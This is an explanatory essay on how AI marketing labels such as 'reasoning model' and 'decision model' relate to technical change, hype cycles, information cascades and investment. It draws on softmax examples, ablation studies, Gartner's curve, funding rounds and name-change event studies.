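# AI Hype and Technical Substance: How Labels Such as "Reasoning Model" and "Decision Model" Attract Investment and Imitators

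## What are a model label, a technical change and a hype cycle?

A model label is a name that companies use to sell a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) model and that other people use to discuss it. "Reasoning model" and "decision model" are two recent examples. A technical change is a difference in a model's architecture, training, data or way of running that someone can describe and test without using the label. Companies usually announce a label and a technical change together, but either can occur without the other.

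The hype cycle, popularised by the consultancy Gartner, is the claim that expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover to a steady level. People now use the phrase loosely for any burst of enthusiasm, but a technology could attract enthusiasm without following the whole cycle, for instance if expectations collapse and never recover.

Sometimes a company gives a technique a catchy name, and money and imitators follow. This happened with reasoning models starting in September 2024, when OpenAI released one that wrote out long intermediate steps before answering. It happened again with decision models starting in September 2026, when TypeSafe released one that returns a probability for each item on a fixed list of options instead of writing text. (TypeSafe itself calls it a "System One model".) Telling the technique from the name takes some knowledge of what a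 language model does.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words. "Learning" could be a single token, but according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) it is more commonly two, "learn" and "-ing". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often between 30,000 and a few hundred thousand.

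Take the prompt "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026). The next word comes about like this:

1. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, here five.
2. The model processes them and outputs one number, a score, for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits.
3. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
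4. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities.
5. It appends that token to the text and goes back to step 2, until the token it picks is a special one that marks the end.

Softmax is simple enough to do by hand. In the notation of *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the scores form a vector $z$, and the probability of token $i$ is

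$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and "Berlin" scores 5, "located" scores 3 and "Bonn" scores 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 171.2, so the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the software picks "Berlin", the text becomes "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and the calculation runs again on six tokens.

That loop produces every answer a chatbot writes, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it in the same form. The two recent labels refer to changes to the loop. A reasoning model repeats it many more times before starting its answer, and a decision model has an output step that produces probabilities over the listed options instead of text.

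### Where the scores come from

"Berlin" gets a 5 because of the model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how an input becomes an output. Most parameters are weights, which set the strength of the connections between the units of a neural network. Training sets the parameters in stages, so nobody writes them by hand.

In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the toy example, the penalty is 0.14 if the text continued with "Berlin" and 4.1 if it continued with "Bonn", so the second case changes the parameters much more. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl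 and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions or a collection of radiology images.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

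An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the finished parameters for anyone to download and modify. A company that wants to build a rival product can fine-tune an open-weight model and skip pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing. It can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, a method known as distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. So when copies of a product appear within weeks, part of the reason may be that copying has become cheap, whatever the merits of the original.

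Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MNIST, an old and very small benchmark, contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Benchmarks make claims checkable, but a score can mislead, most obviously when the test questions are in the training data. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in tests and worse in real use.

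### One name, three things

A single name can refer to a technical change, a product that uses it, and the label used to market it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Someone who says that "ChatGPT got better at research" may mean that a model has new parameters or that the product has a better search tool.

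The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, compares models working alone with the same family of models inside a "harness", meaning the software that organises their work. On one problem in combinatorics GPT-5.5 Pro alone found no solution, while Danus, a system that runs a group of agents on GPT-5.5 and keeps a shared record of verified facts, solved it in about five days. This is a real technical change in the way of running a model, and the model's parameters had no part in it. (Some of the gain may be due simply to five days of computing, which is the sort of question that comparisons have to settle.)

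Labels vary enormously in how much technical change they describe. "Convolutional network" describes a large change. In an ordinary, fully connected network, every pixel of an image feeds into every unit of the next layer, and the network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, point out that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way and retraining such a network would give identical results. A convolutional network instead applies the same small detector, say five pixels by five, at every position, so its structure reflects the layout of the image. Anyone can describe and test this difference without using the label.

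The label "supervised fine-tuning" refers to a small technical change. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) introduces it as "no different from pre-training", with the same next-token objective and the same penalty. Only the data and the stage of training differ, although the name suggests a separate technology. The change is still very useful, since it is a large part of how a program that merely continues text becomes one that answers questions.

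Sometimes only the name changes. Yann LeCun, who built convolutional networks at Bell Labs in the late 1980s, described such a case to Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*. He said that after the perceptron, an early learning machine, lost its standing as a path to AI in the late 1960s, the people working on it kept doing the same work under other names. One branch became "adaptive filters" and another "statistical pattern recognition", which he thought sounded more serious. Adaptive filters became essential to modems and mobile phones, so a new name without a technical change doesn't prove that the work is poor.

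### Baselines and ablations

Telling these cases apart takes experiments, which rely mainly on baselines and ablations. A baseline is the older method that researchers compare a new one with. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much of the gain that part produced.

Suppose a company's spam filter catches 80% of spam. The company releases a new version that catches 90%, and credits the improvement to an added component it calls the Focus Layer. But it also trained the new version on five times as many emails and removed the mislabelled ones. An engineer then tests each change separately. The old filter trained on the new emails catches 89%, and the filter with the Focus Layer trained on the old emails catches 81%. The announcement's figures were correct, but nine of the ten points came from the data.

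The digit-reading experiments of Simard and colleagues have nearly this shape, except that they credited the data themselves. They enlarged the MNIST training set with distorted copies of its digits. Some distortions were simple ("affine"), such as rotating or skewing the image. Others were "elastic", smooth random warps that imitate small uncontrolled movements of the hand. These were the error rates on the test digits:

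| Network | Original digits only | With affine distortions | With elastic distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, two layers | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | not reported | 0.6% | 0.4% |

On 10,000 test images, better training data cut the plain network's mistakes from 160 to 70 with no change in architecture. Switching to a convolutional network then cut them to 40. Better data therefore accounts for 90 of the 120 mistakes eliminated, although that split depends on which change is made first. The convolutional network makes 50 fewer mistakes than the plain one when both are trained with affine distortions, but only 30 fewer with elastic distortions. The table has no result for a convolutional network trained on the original digits alone.

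The same paper shows how an old baseline can mislead. In a 1998 paper, a very similar plain network trained with affine distortions had an error rate of 1.6%. Simard and colleagues got 1.1% from theirs. They suggest that the improvement came from faster computers, which allowed far more passes over the data, and from a different error function, which sped up training. Anyone who compared a new method from 2003 with the 1998 figure would have attributed to it half a percentage point of improvement that the old method could also have achieved. A fair baseline therefore needs to be matched, with the same underlying pretrained model (if there is one), the same data and the same tuning effort.

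Researchers have complained for years that colleagues skip these steps. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, write that authors too often propose many tweaks at once without proper ablations, and that sometimes only one of the changes produced the improvement. They suspect that peer review encourages this by rewarding novelty. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) goes further and says that gains credited to a new architecture come "most often" from work such as data preparation and tuning. That is a judgement from experience, and architecture does sometimes matter, as it did with the convolutional network. Lipton and Steinhardt also concede that ablations can be impractical when computing is scarce, and that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

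### "Deep learning" as a label

"Deep learning" is probably the most successful label in the field's history, and its proponents chose it partly because neural networks had a poor reputation. Neural networks were very popular in the early 1990s but then fell out of favour. Simard and colleagues recall that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were more likely to be rejected. Papers whose titles mentioned support vector machines, a rival method with a tidier mathematical theory, did better.

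LeCun says that he and his allies, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rebranded the approach because people had come to mock the old name. They also wanted a slightly broader term that covered any learning machine with several nonlinear steps. It is unclear who thought of the phrase. LeCun told Mitchell that nobody remembers, while *Neurons spike back* (2018), a sociological history by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, credits it to Hinton in 2006. An earlier generation had made a similar move in 1986, publishing under the title "Parallel Distributed Processing" to escape the bad reputation of "connectionism".

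Accounts differ on whether the mockery was deserved. LeCun maintains that the networks already worked very well and that people dropped them because the theory was unsatisfying. A computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed recalls that only about five laboratories in the world could train them, and that LeCun's ten-layer network did no better than what others had. According to this researcher, LeCun replied at the time that there wasn't enough data. Both accounts may be accurate if the method was sound but the conditions it needed did not yet exist.

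The new name did have an effect of its own. When NIPS turned down a deep learning workshop in 2007, the group held an unofficial one, and hundreds of people came. After that, LeCun says, there were enough interested researchers for the group's papers to reach reviewers who understood them. In those years the group also attached a technical idea to the name. They believed that a deep network needed unsupervised pre-training, layer by layer, before ordinary training could work (a different procedure from the next-token pre-training of language models). A few adjustments, including a simpler activation function and proper normalisation, later made this unnecessary. A 2011 blog post on that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011*, noted that the "once disreputable" word "neural" was coming back in place of "deep learning", perhaps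 because one group had shown that single-layer networks could work surprisingly well.

Then, in 2012, AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition so clearly that the computer vision field switched to neural networks within about two years. The basic design dated from the 1980s, and what had changed was mostly the data and computing power available. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that AlexNet needed both the ImageNet dataset and CUDA, the Nvidia platform that opened graphics chips to other kinds of computation, to succeed. Cardon and colleagues cite a 2009 result that those chips could train a network up to 70 times faster.

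So the label came first, the large gains followed about five years later, and the technical idea first tied to the label contributed little to them. The large investments came last. Microsoft and others had taken an interest in speech recognition a few years before, but Google hired Hinton and his two co-authors, and Facebook recruited LeCun, only after the ImageNet result. An investor in 2013 could therefore look at a public demonstration. With reasoning models and decision models, the name, the first results, the investors and the imitators all appeared close together, so the order of events is much less help in judging what investment and imitation show about the technique.

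## How does excitement direct money towards some technical approaches?

An investor who backs a new kind of model within weeks of its announcement has had little time to test it, so the decision has to rest partly on other things, such as who else is investing and how long the enthusiasm seems likely to last. The best-known description of how enthusiasm develops is the hype cycle, which the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. Gartner's analysts have published new charts every year since, placing dozens of technologies along one curve.

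### Gartner's curve

Gartner divides the curve into five phases:

1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough, a product launch or some other event gets people talking.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: more people use the product, but there is still more hype than proof.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. Slope of Enlightenment: early adopters start to see benefits, and others work out how to adapt the technology to their needs.
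5. Plateau of Productivity: the benefits are visible to many users and the technology goes mainstream.

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) also describes where the money goes. At the trigger there are usually only laboratory prototypes, and venture capitalists may provide a little early funding. The climb is a good time for them to invest, and at the peak they may want to sell. The number of vendors also grows at the peak. Most newcomers are start-ups and small firms that use the hype for their own marketing, although almost nobody has adopted the technology yet and any products perform poorly. Then the bad press begins, companies fail or merge, and shares in the survivors become cheap. So even on Gartner's account, imitators tend to arrive before there is much evidence that the technology works, and their arrival is weak evidence that it does.

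The vertical axis is harder to interpret. The 2003 chart plots "visibility" against "maturity", and more recent charts plot "expectations" over time, but neither vertical axis has a unit. Linden and Fenn write that analysts place each technology by consensus, relying more on the level of hype in the early phases and more on maturity later, so the quantity behind the curve changes partway along it. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* reports that the inputs include stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from Gartner's clients. The scale also differs between technologies. Linden and Fenn expected Web services to attract far more attention than mesh networking, even though both could sit at the top of the curve.

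The 2003 guide allows many exceptions to the curve. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, swing repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghosts" stay in the trough for a long time, and some technologies go extinct before they reach the plateau. With so many exceptions, almost no technology's history would be evidence against the curve, so a useful test has to measure how often technologies follow the standard path.

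*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined 46 technologies on Gartner's energy and utilities charts for 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it), it also counted news articles and internet searches, which measure attention more directly. Three technologies from one industry is a small sample, but the paper "strongly criticize[d]" Gartner's approach and suggested that the firm base it on an explicit mathematical model. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and again found that the firm's reports were not consistent in the way the model requires.

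For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts. He found that the technologies on the original 1995 chart had very different fates. Object-oriented programming had become so common that nobody noticed it, "emergent computing" had vanished, and speech recognition had taken decades longer than people expected. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well". The technology writer David Gerard points to the smartphone, which appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been at the peak.

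In August 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work in a column, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and widespread adoption. Cloud computing, solar power and social media became widespread without a bust. Web3, carbon nanotubes and the 3D printer in every home had a boom and bust and have not meaningfully recovered. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, the column estimated that six in ten never rose again. These figures are rough because they depend on Gartner's own placements, which Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania calls "vibe-based data" in the same column. But they would have to be very wrong for recovery to be the normal outcome.

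Attention does often rise sharply and then fall, as in the hype cycle. The recovery that is supposed to follow reassures investors, but it is the part of the cycle with the least support. Dedehayir and Steinert suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without assuming that one follows another.

AI is hard to place on the curve because corporate customers, consumers and investors have had different expectations of it, and one curve can't represent them all. The August 2024 column reported that only 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year, and treated this as a sign of fading enthusiasm. In December 2026 Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share of American businesses using AI at a quarter, also from Census Bureau figures (the survey questions may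 differ, but the gap is large). In between, The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* quoted John Lovelock of Gartner, who said that many bosses were sliding into the trough because generative AI was making slow progress inside their companies. Meanwhile, some 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were still spending heavily on data centres.

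### Promises that attract money and people

Sociologists of technology treat expectations about a technology as a cause of how it develops. The usual reference is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises it as arguing that a promise about a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

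Sociologists call such expectations "performative", a term philosophers of language use for sentences that do something when spoken, such as "I promise". Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, explains that a spoken promise creates an obligation, whereas a technology can be said to have "promise" without anyone committing to anything. People still act on the future they expect. Nerlich quotes an influential article by Harro van Lente and colleagues, according to which expectations work by "attracting the interest of necessary allies", including investors, regulators and users, and by giving each of them a role.

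Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises are especially important before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful and somebody has to keep paying for it. Their example is clinical biotechnology, but deep learning also fits, since its new name drew researchers about five years before the large gains came.

Once "reasoning model" becomes a label, a fund can form an investment thesis around it, an engineer can put it on a CV, and a customer can ask a supplier why it doesn't offer one. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that hype presses people to act before an opportunity disappears. The people closest to a technology also have unusual influence over which futures seem possible. *The Compulsory Imaginary* uses Stephen Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision" for this and applies it to essays about artificial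 general intelligence.

The money a promise attracts can pay for better data, more chips and more attempts, which helps with engineering problems that more effort can solve. It can't make a technique work if the idea behind it is wrong. It is also hard to tell whether a promise contributed to any single success, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. An investor who sees a heavily funded approach doing well should therefore ask how a rival approach would have done with the same money, though there is usually no way to know.

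### How a crowd of sensible investors can be wrong

In the sociologists' account, early believers may turn out to be right because other people followed them. A crowd can also settle on the wrong answer when following has no effect on the technique. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in. An information cascade starts when someone's best choice is to copy the people ahead of them, whatever their own evidence indicates.

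Suppose that a new technique is equally likely to be good or worthless. Investing in it costs ½ and returns 1 if the technique is good and 0 if it is worthless. Each investor privately checks the technique, and the result is right two times in three. Investors decide one after another, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the results of the earlier checks. An investor who finds the odds even tosses a coin to decide.

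Ana goes first. She has only her own check, so she invests if it came out well and declines if it didn't.

Ben sees Ana's choice and can work out what her check showed. If she invested and his check is also good, he invests. If she invested but his check is bad, the two results cancel out, the odds are even again, and he tosses a coin.

Chloe sees that Ana and Ben have both invested, and her own check is bad. To see what she should do, imagine 27 good techniques and 27 worthless ones going through the same process:

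| | Good techniques | Worthless techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 27 | 27 |
| Ana and Ben both invest | 15 | 6 |
| ...and Chloe's check is bad | 5 | 4 |

The technique is good in five out of nine cases like Chloe's. Those odds are better than even, so she invests despite her own evidence. Dev, who comes after her, knows that she would have invested whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, so he invests too, as does everyone after him.

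The same thing happens in reverse if Ana and Ben both decline. If one invests and the other declines, their results cancel out and Chloe is in the same position Ana was.

The chance of a wrong crowd now takes only a little arithmetic. For a good technique, the chance that Ana and Ben both invest is ⅔ × (⅔ + ½ × ⅓) = 5/9. The chance that they both decline is ⅓ × (⅓ + ½ × ⅔) = 2/9. The remaining 2/9 is the chance that they split and the process restarts. Since restarts don't favour either side, the chance that the crowd ends up declining a good technique is 2/9 ÷ (5/9 + 2/9), which is 2/7. By symmetry it backs a worthless one just as often. With $p$ for the accuracy of each check, the general formula is

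$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

At an accuracy of 60% the crowd is wrong about 37% of the time, and at 90% about 6%.

Two in seven is about 29%, and an investor who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time. Watching other investors hardly helps because most of the evidence stays private. If eleven investors published the results of their checks and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 12% of the time. With 101 investors, they would be wrong about three times in ten thousand. In the cascade, the hundredth investor has no more information than Chloe had. Cascades also form quickly. After ten investors, the chance that one hasn't started is about 1 in 1,800.

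A small difference in expertise changes the outcome a lot. Lecture notes on the model describe a result by Bikhchandani and colleagues, in which everyone copies Ana at once if her check is even slightly more accurate than theirs. A well-known venture firm can have this effect even when every investor acts rationally. The later investors would be better off if Ana's check were slightly less accurate than theirs, because Ben would then act on his own result and they could learn from his choice.

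Cascades break easily because they rest on only the first few investors' choices. Suppose a hundred investors have followed Ana and Ben, and then a researcher publishes a controlled comparison that goes against the technique. The comparison is no more reliable than a private check. Ana and Ben's choices had put the odds at 5 to 2 in favour. The comparison halves those odds, and an investor whose own check is also bad halves them again, to 5 to 8, and declines. Investors are now using their own evidence again. If public results keep arriving, the crowd eventually settles on the right answer. This is the strongest practical argument for baselines, ablations and open weights, since each turns private evidence into public evidence.

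Because these crowds break easily, they can also reverse when little has changed. In another version of the model, the checks are 90% accurate, and after a hundred investors have decided, there is a 5% chance that the technique's value has flipped. The crowd then reverses more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the value flips.

The model differs most from real AI funding in its fixed price, since a company's valuation rises when investors crowd in. If the cost in the example rose from 0.5 to 0.6 after Ana and Ben invested, Chloe would decline after a bad check, because five in nine is only about 0.56, and her choice would again reveal what her check found. Investors also talk to one another, commission technical reviews and try products before they pay. The model therefore proves that a cascade can happen among careful people, but not that any particular funding rush was one.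 Showing that would require knowing what the investors privately believed.

### Good reasons to follow

Copying a technique can make sense even for a company that doubts it. In the example, investing costs half of what a good technique returns, so investors need to be at least 50% confident that the technique is good. If copying cost only a twentieth of that return, 5% confidence would be enough. Ana would then copy the technique even if her check suggested it was bad, because it would still have a one in three chance of being good, and everyone after her would do the same.

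A company that can fine-tune an open-weight model and skip pre-training is in a similar position. When copying is that cheap, a long list of imitators shows only that the possible payoff is large compared with the cost. Observers learn much more from expensive commitments, such as a company retraining its main model around the new technique or a customer replacing a system that works.

Venture capital works similarly. A fund that makes 20 investments of $10 million, loses 19 of them completely and gets back 50 times its money on the last has turned $200 million into $500 million. Its partners can think that each company will probably fail and still be right to invest in all of them. Missing the one winner costs far more than backing another loser, so a fund has reason to bet on every category that might produce a winner, and labels make those categories easy to see.

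Fear of being on the wrong platform also directs money towards the leading approach. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish their theory from cases where a choice becomes more valuable as more people make it, and they mention the Betamax video system as a better technology that this effect drove out. In AI, programming tools, engineers with the right experience and customers' integrations gather around the leading approach, so a company may reasonably choose it despite considering it slightly worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite work by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein on managers who imitate earlier managers to protect their own reputations. A fund manager who loses money on the same company as everyone else can explain the loss to clients more easily than one who loses it alone. Imitation is therefore sensible for the manager, though it may not be for the clients.

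Finally, a bubble can leave something useful behind. The Free exchange column describes the British railway mania, when Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill bought shares. After the crash, the railway companies used the capital they had raised to build lines across the country. In the dotcom crash of 2000, 135 big internet companies failed, but telecoms firms had already laid the fibre-optic cables that today's internet runs on.

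This is a good argument that a bubble can benefit society but a poor reason to buy shares in one, because the people who lost money were often not the ones who later used the cables. The comparison with AI is also inexact. Data centre buildings and power connections last for decades, but the chips inside become outdated within years, so an AI bust would leave behind less durable infrastructure than the railways did.

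### Research that suits the chips

Infrastructure also affects which ideas look good. Sara Hooker named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks trailed other methods for decades on ordinary processors, then overtook them on graphics chips, which are very good at the matrix multiplications that make up most of a network's computation.

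In one of Hooker's examples, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. The idea was the same, but a researcher with only ordinary processors would have had good reason to think it impractical.

Since then chip makers have designed products specifically for neural networks, and Hooker worries that this makes it more expensive to try anything else. When an approach succeeds on the current chips, companies buy more of them, and manufacturers tune the next generation to that approach. An alternative that needs a different pattern of computation then runs slowly, does badly in comparisons and attracts less money. Even an honest comparison with a matched baseline doesn't remove the established approach's advantage, because both methods run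 on chips that suit it.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed the topics of AI papers in a large preprint database and found that their diversity had stopped growing in recent years. Work involving private companies was less diverse than academic work but more influential, as measured by citations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and worked less on other AI methods, the social implications of AI and applications such as health.

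These results predate ChatGPT, so they can't show the effects of the language model boom. They also don't settle whether the narrowing was a mistake. Researchers ought to gather around a method that works better, and deep learning did work better on many problems. The concern in this research is that the field may have converged too early, before anyone had properly explored the alternatives. This is the cascade model's problem applied to research topics instead of investments, and it is equally hard to check because the evidence would have to come from research that people didn't do.

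### Do unfashionable approaches starve?

Three approaches that depart from the standard language model help test whether money follows only the dominant label. If it did, they should have had trouble raising any. A world model learns to predict how an environment changes, so that a system can plan within it. A diffusion language model starts with a rough or blanked-out passage and refines many tokens at once, while an ordinary model writes one token at a time. A state-space model reads text while updating a fixed-size summary, so it doesn't have to compare each token with all the earlier ones.

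All three raised money in 2025 and 2026:

| Company | Approach | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesia | State-space models, mainly for speech | March 2025 | $64 million |
| Cartesia | State-space models, mainly for speech | October 2025 | $100 million |
| Inception | Diffusion language models | November 2025 | $50 million |
| World Labs | World models | February 2026 | $1 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models | March 2026 | $1.03 billion |

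So the strong version of the claim is false. A start-up with an unusual architecture could raise tens of millions of dollars, enough to train small and medium-sized models and sell a product.

The five rounds add up to about $2.2 billion, which is still small next to the money going to the leading language model companies. OpenAI announced a single round of $40 billion in March 2025, and Anthropic announced one of $13 billion that September. Inception's round was one eight-hundredth the size of OpenAI's. Some of that difference is reasonable, because OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and enormous computing bills. But it means nobody has tested the alternatives at the scale at which ordinary language models became impressive, and a comparison between a small diffusion model and a much larger standard one is weak evidence of which approach is better.

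The table also shows that investors back researchers with strong reputations. Yann LeCun, who has argued for years that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence, founded AMI Labs. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, co-founded World Labs. Albert Gu, a co-founder of Cartesia, did much of the research on state-space models, and Stefano Ermon of Inception did early work on diffusion models. These founders resemble the well-informed Ana of the cascade model, whose choice others copy at once. Investors' belief in an approach is hard to separate from their belief in the person behind it.

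By early 2026 "world model" was arguably a fashionable label as well, though it covered quite different techniques. World Labs makes models that generate three-dimensional scenes that people can explore and edit, while LeCun's company is developing models that predict abstract summaries of what will happen next, without generating every detail. The two companies raised almost the same amount within a month of each other, and a reader who saw only the label would think they were building the same thing.

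This test also misses failed funding rounds, because only successful ones get press releases. Supporters of an unfunded approach may have moved on to something easier to fund. The rounds above show that some alternatives were funded, but not how many weren't.

### The share sell-off of autumn 2026

All of these rounds took place before investors became more nervous. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Chip shares did worse, with the PHLX index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026).

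Since the sell-off, a listed company that pays for data centres by issuing shares has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and lenders can see that shareholders are worried. This matters most for approaches that depend on ever larger data centres. In principle it could make cheaper alternatives more attractive, although investors who have just lost money may also become less willing to try anything unusual.

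The fall in technology shares did not reveal much about which techniques work. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed the worries as financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. A model could be a large technical advance and still be a bad investment at October's prices, and a chip maker's shares fall in the same way whether its customers are training good models or bad ones. The fall also does not show that Gartner's trough has begun or that a recovery will follow, because share prices are only one of the things Gartner's analysts look at, and most technologies that enter the trough stay there.

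World Labs, AMI Labs, Inception and Cartesia have no daily share price, so if investors have changed their minds about world models, diffusion or state-space models, the first clear sign will be the terms of these companies' next funding rounds.

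## Does a fashionable label raise money when nothing technical has changed?

A fashionable name can push up a company's share price on its own, at least for a while. The best evidence comes from listed companies that changed their names, because investors learn the new name on a known date and the share price adjusts within hours, usually before the business has had time to change.

### Measuring what a name is worth

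A share that rises after a name change proves little if the whole market rose that week. Economists therefore run an event study, which compares the share's return with the return it would probably have had without the announcement. The difference is the abnormal return. For company $i$ on day $t$, a common version is

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the share's return and $R_{mt}$ is the market's. Researchers estimate $\alpha_i$ (the share's usual drift) and $\beta_i$ (how strongly it usually moves with the market) from an earlier, uneventful period. If a share with no drift usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and it rises 10% when the market rises 2%, its abnormal return is 10% − 1.5 × 2% = 7%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

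Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that switched to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' cumulative abnormal return was about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. Studies of ordinary name changes had found average gains of less than 2%, too small to distinguish from chance.

The gain was also about the same regardless of how much business the company did on the internet. A company that already sold everything online had little to announce except the new name, while one with no internet business was suggesting a complete change of direction. If investors had been responding to news about the business, the two should have had different returns.

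Cooper and colleagues found no decline afterwards and described the increase in value as permanent. But for companies that renamed themselves in 1998 and 1999, the boom continued for months afterwards. Rau writes on his website that a follow-up study found investors reacted positively when companies removed "dot.com" from their names after the crash of 2000. So the value of the name depended on investor sentiment.

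The 74% figure also needs some care because almost all 95 companies traded over the counter and not on a major exchange, as Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, points out. A few buyers can move the price of a rarely traded share a long way, and the company might not have been able to sell many new shares at the higher price.

Lamont's *Name changes as a bubble symptom* also describes cases where the company announced nothing. Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery company based in New Jersey, has no connection with the territory of Greenland, yet its share price swung in March 2025 and January 2026 when the territory was in the news. In late 2024, shares in several companies with "quantum" in their names rose sharply when quantum computing became fashionable, although the companies did no quantum computing. These are anecdotes, but they isolate the effect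 of the name better than any rebrand does, because investors had no new strategy to react to.

### Blockchain names and AI names

The next large wave of name changes came with the cryptocurrency boom. In December 2017 the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares rose almost 300%.

Researchers agree that blockchain names and announcements raised share prices, but disagree about how long the gains lasted. *Blockchain hysteria* (Jain and Jain, 2019) found positive abnormal returns for two months after companies added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names, and negative abnormal returns after five months. *The impact of blockchain related name changes on corporate performance* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2020) found a persistent premium, although the companies' short-term profitability fell. The second paper covered only 31 companies, according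 to Lamont, and samples that small can easily give different results.

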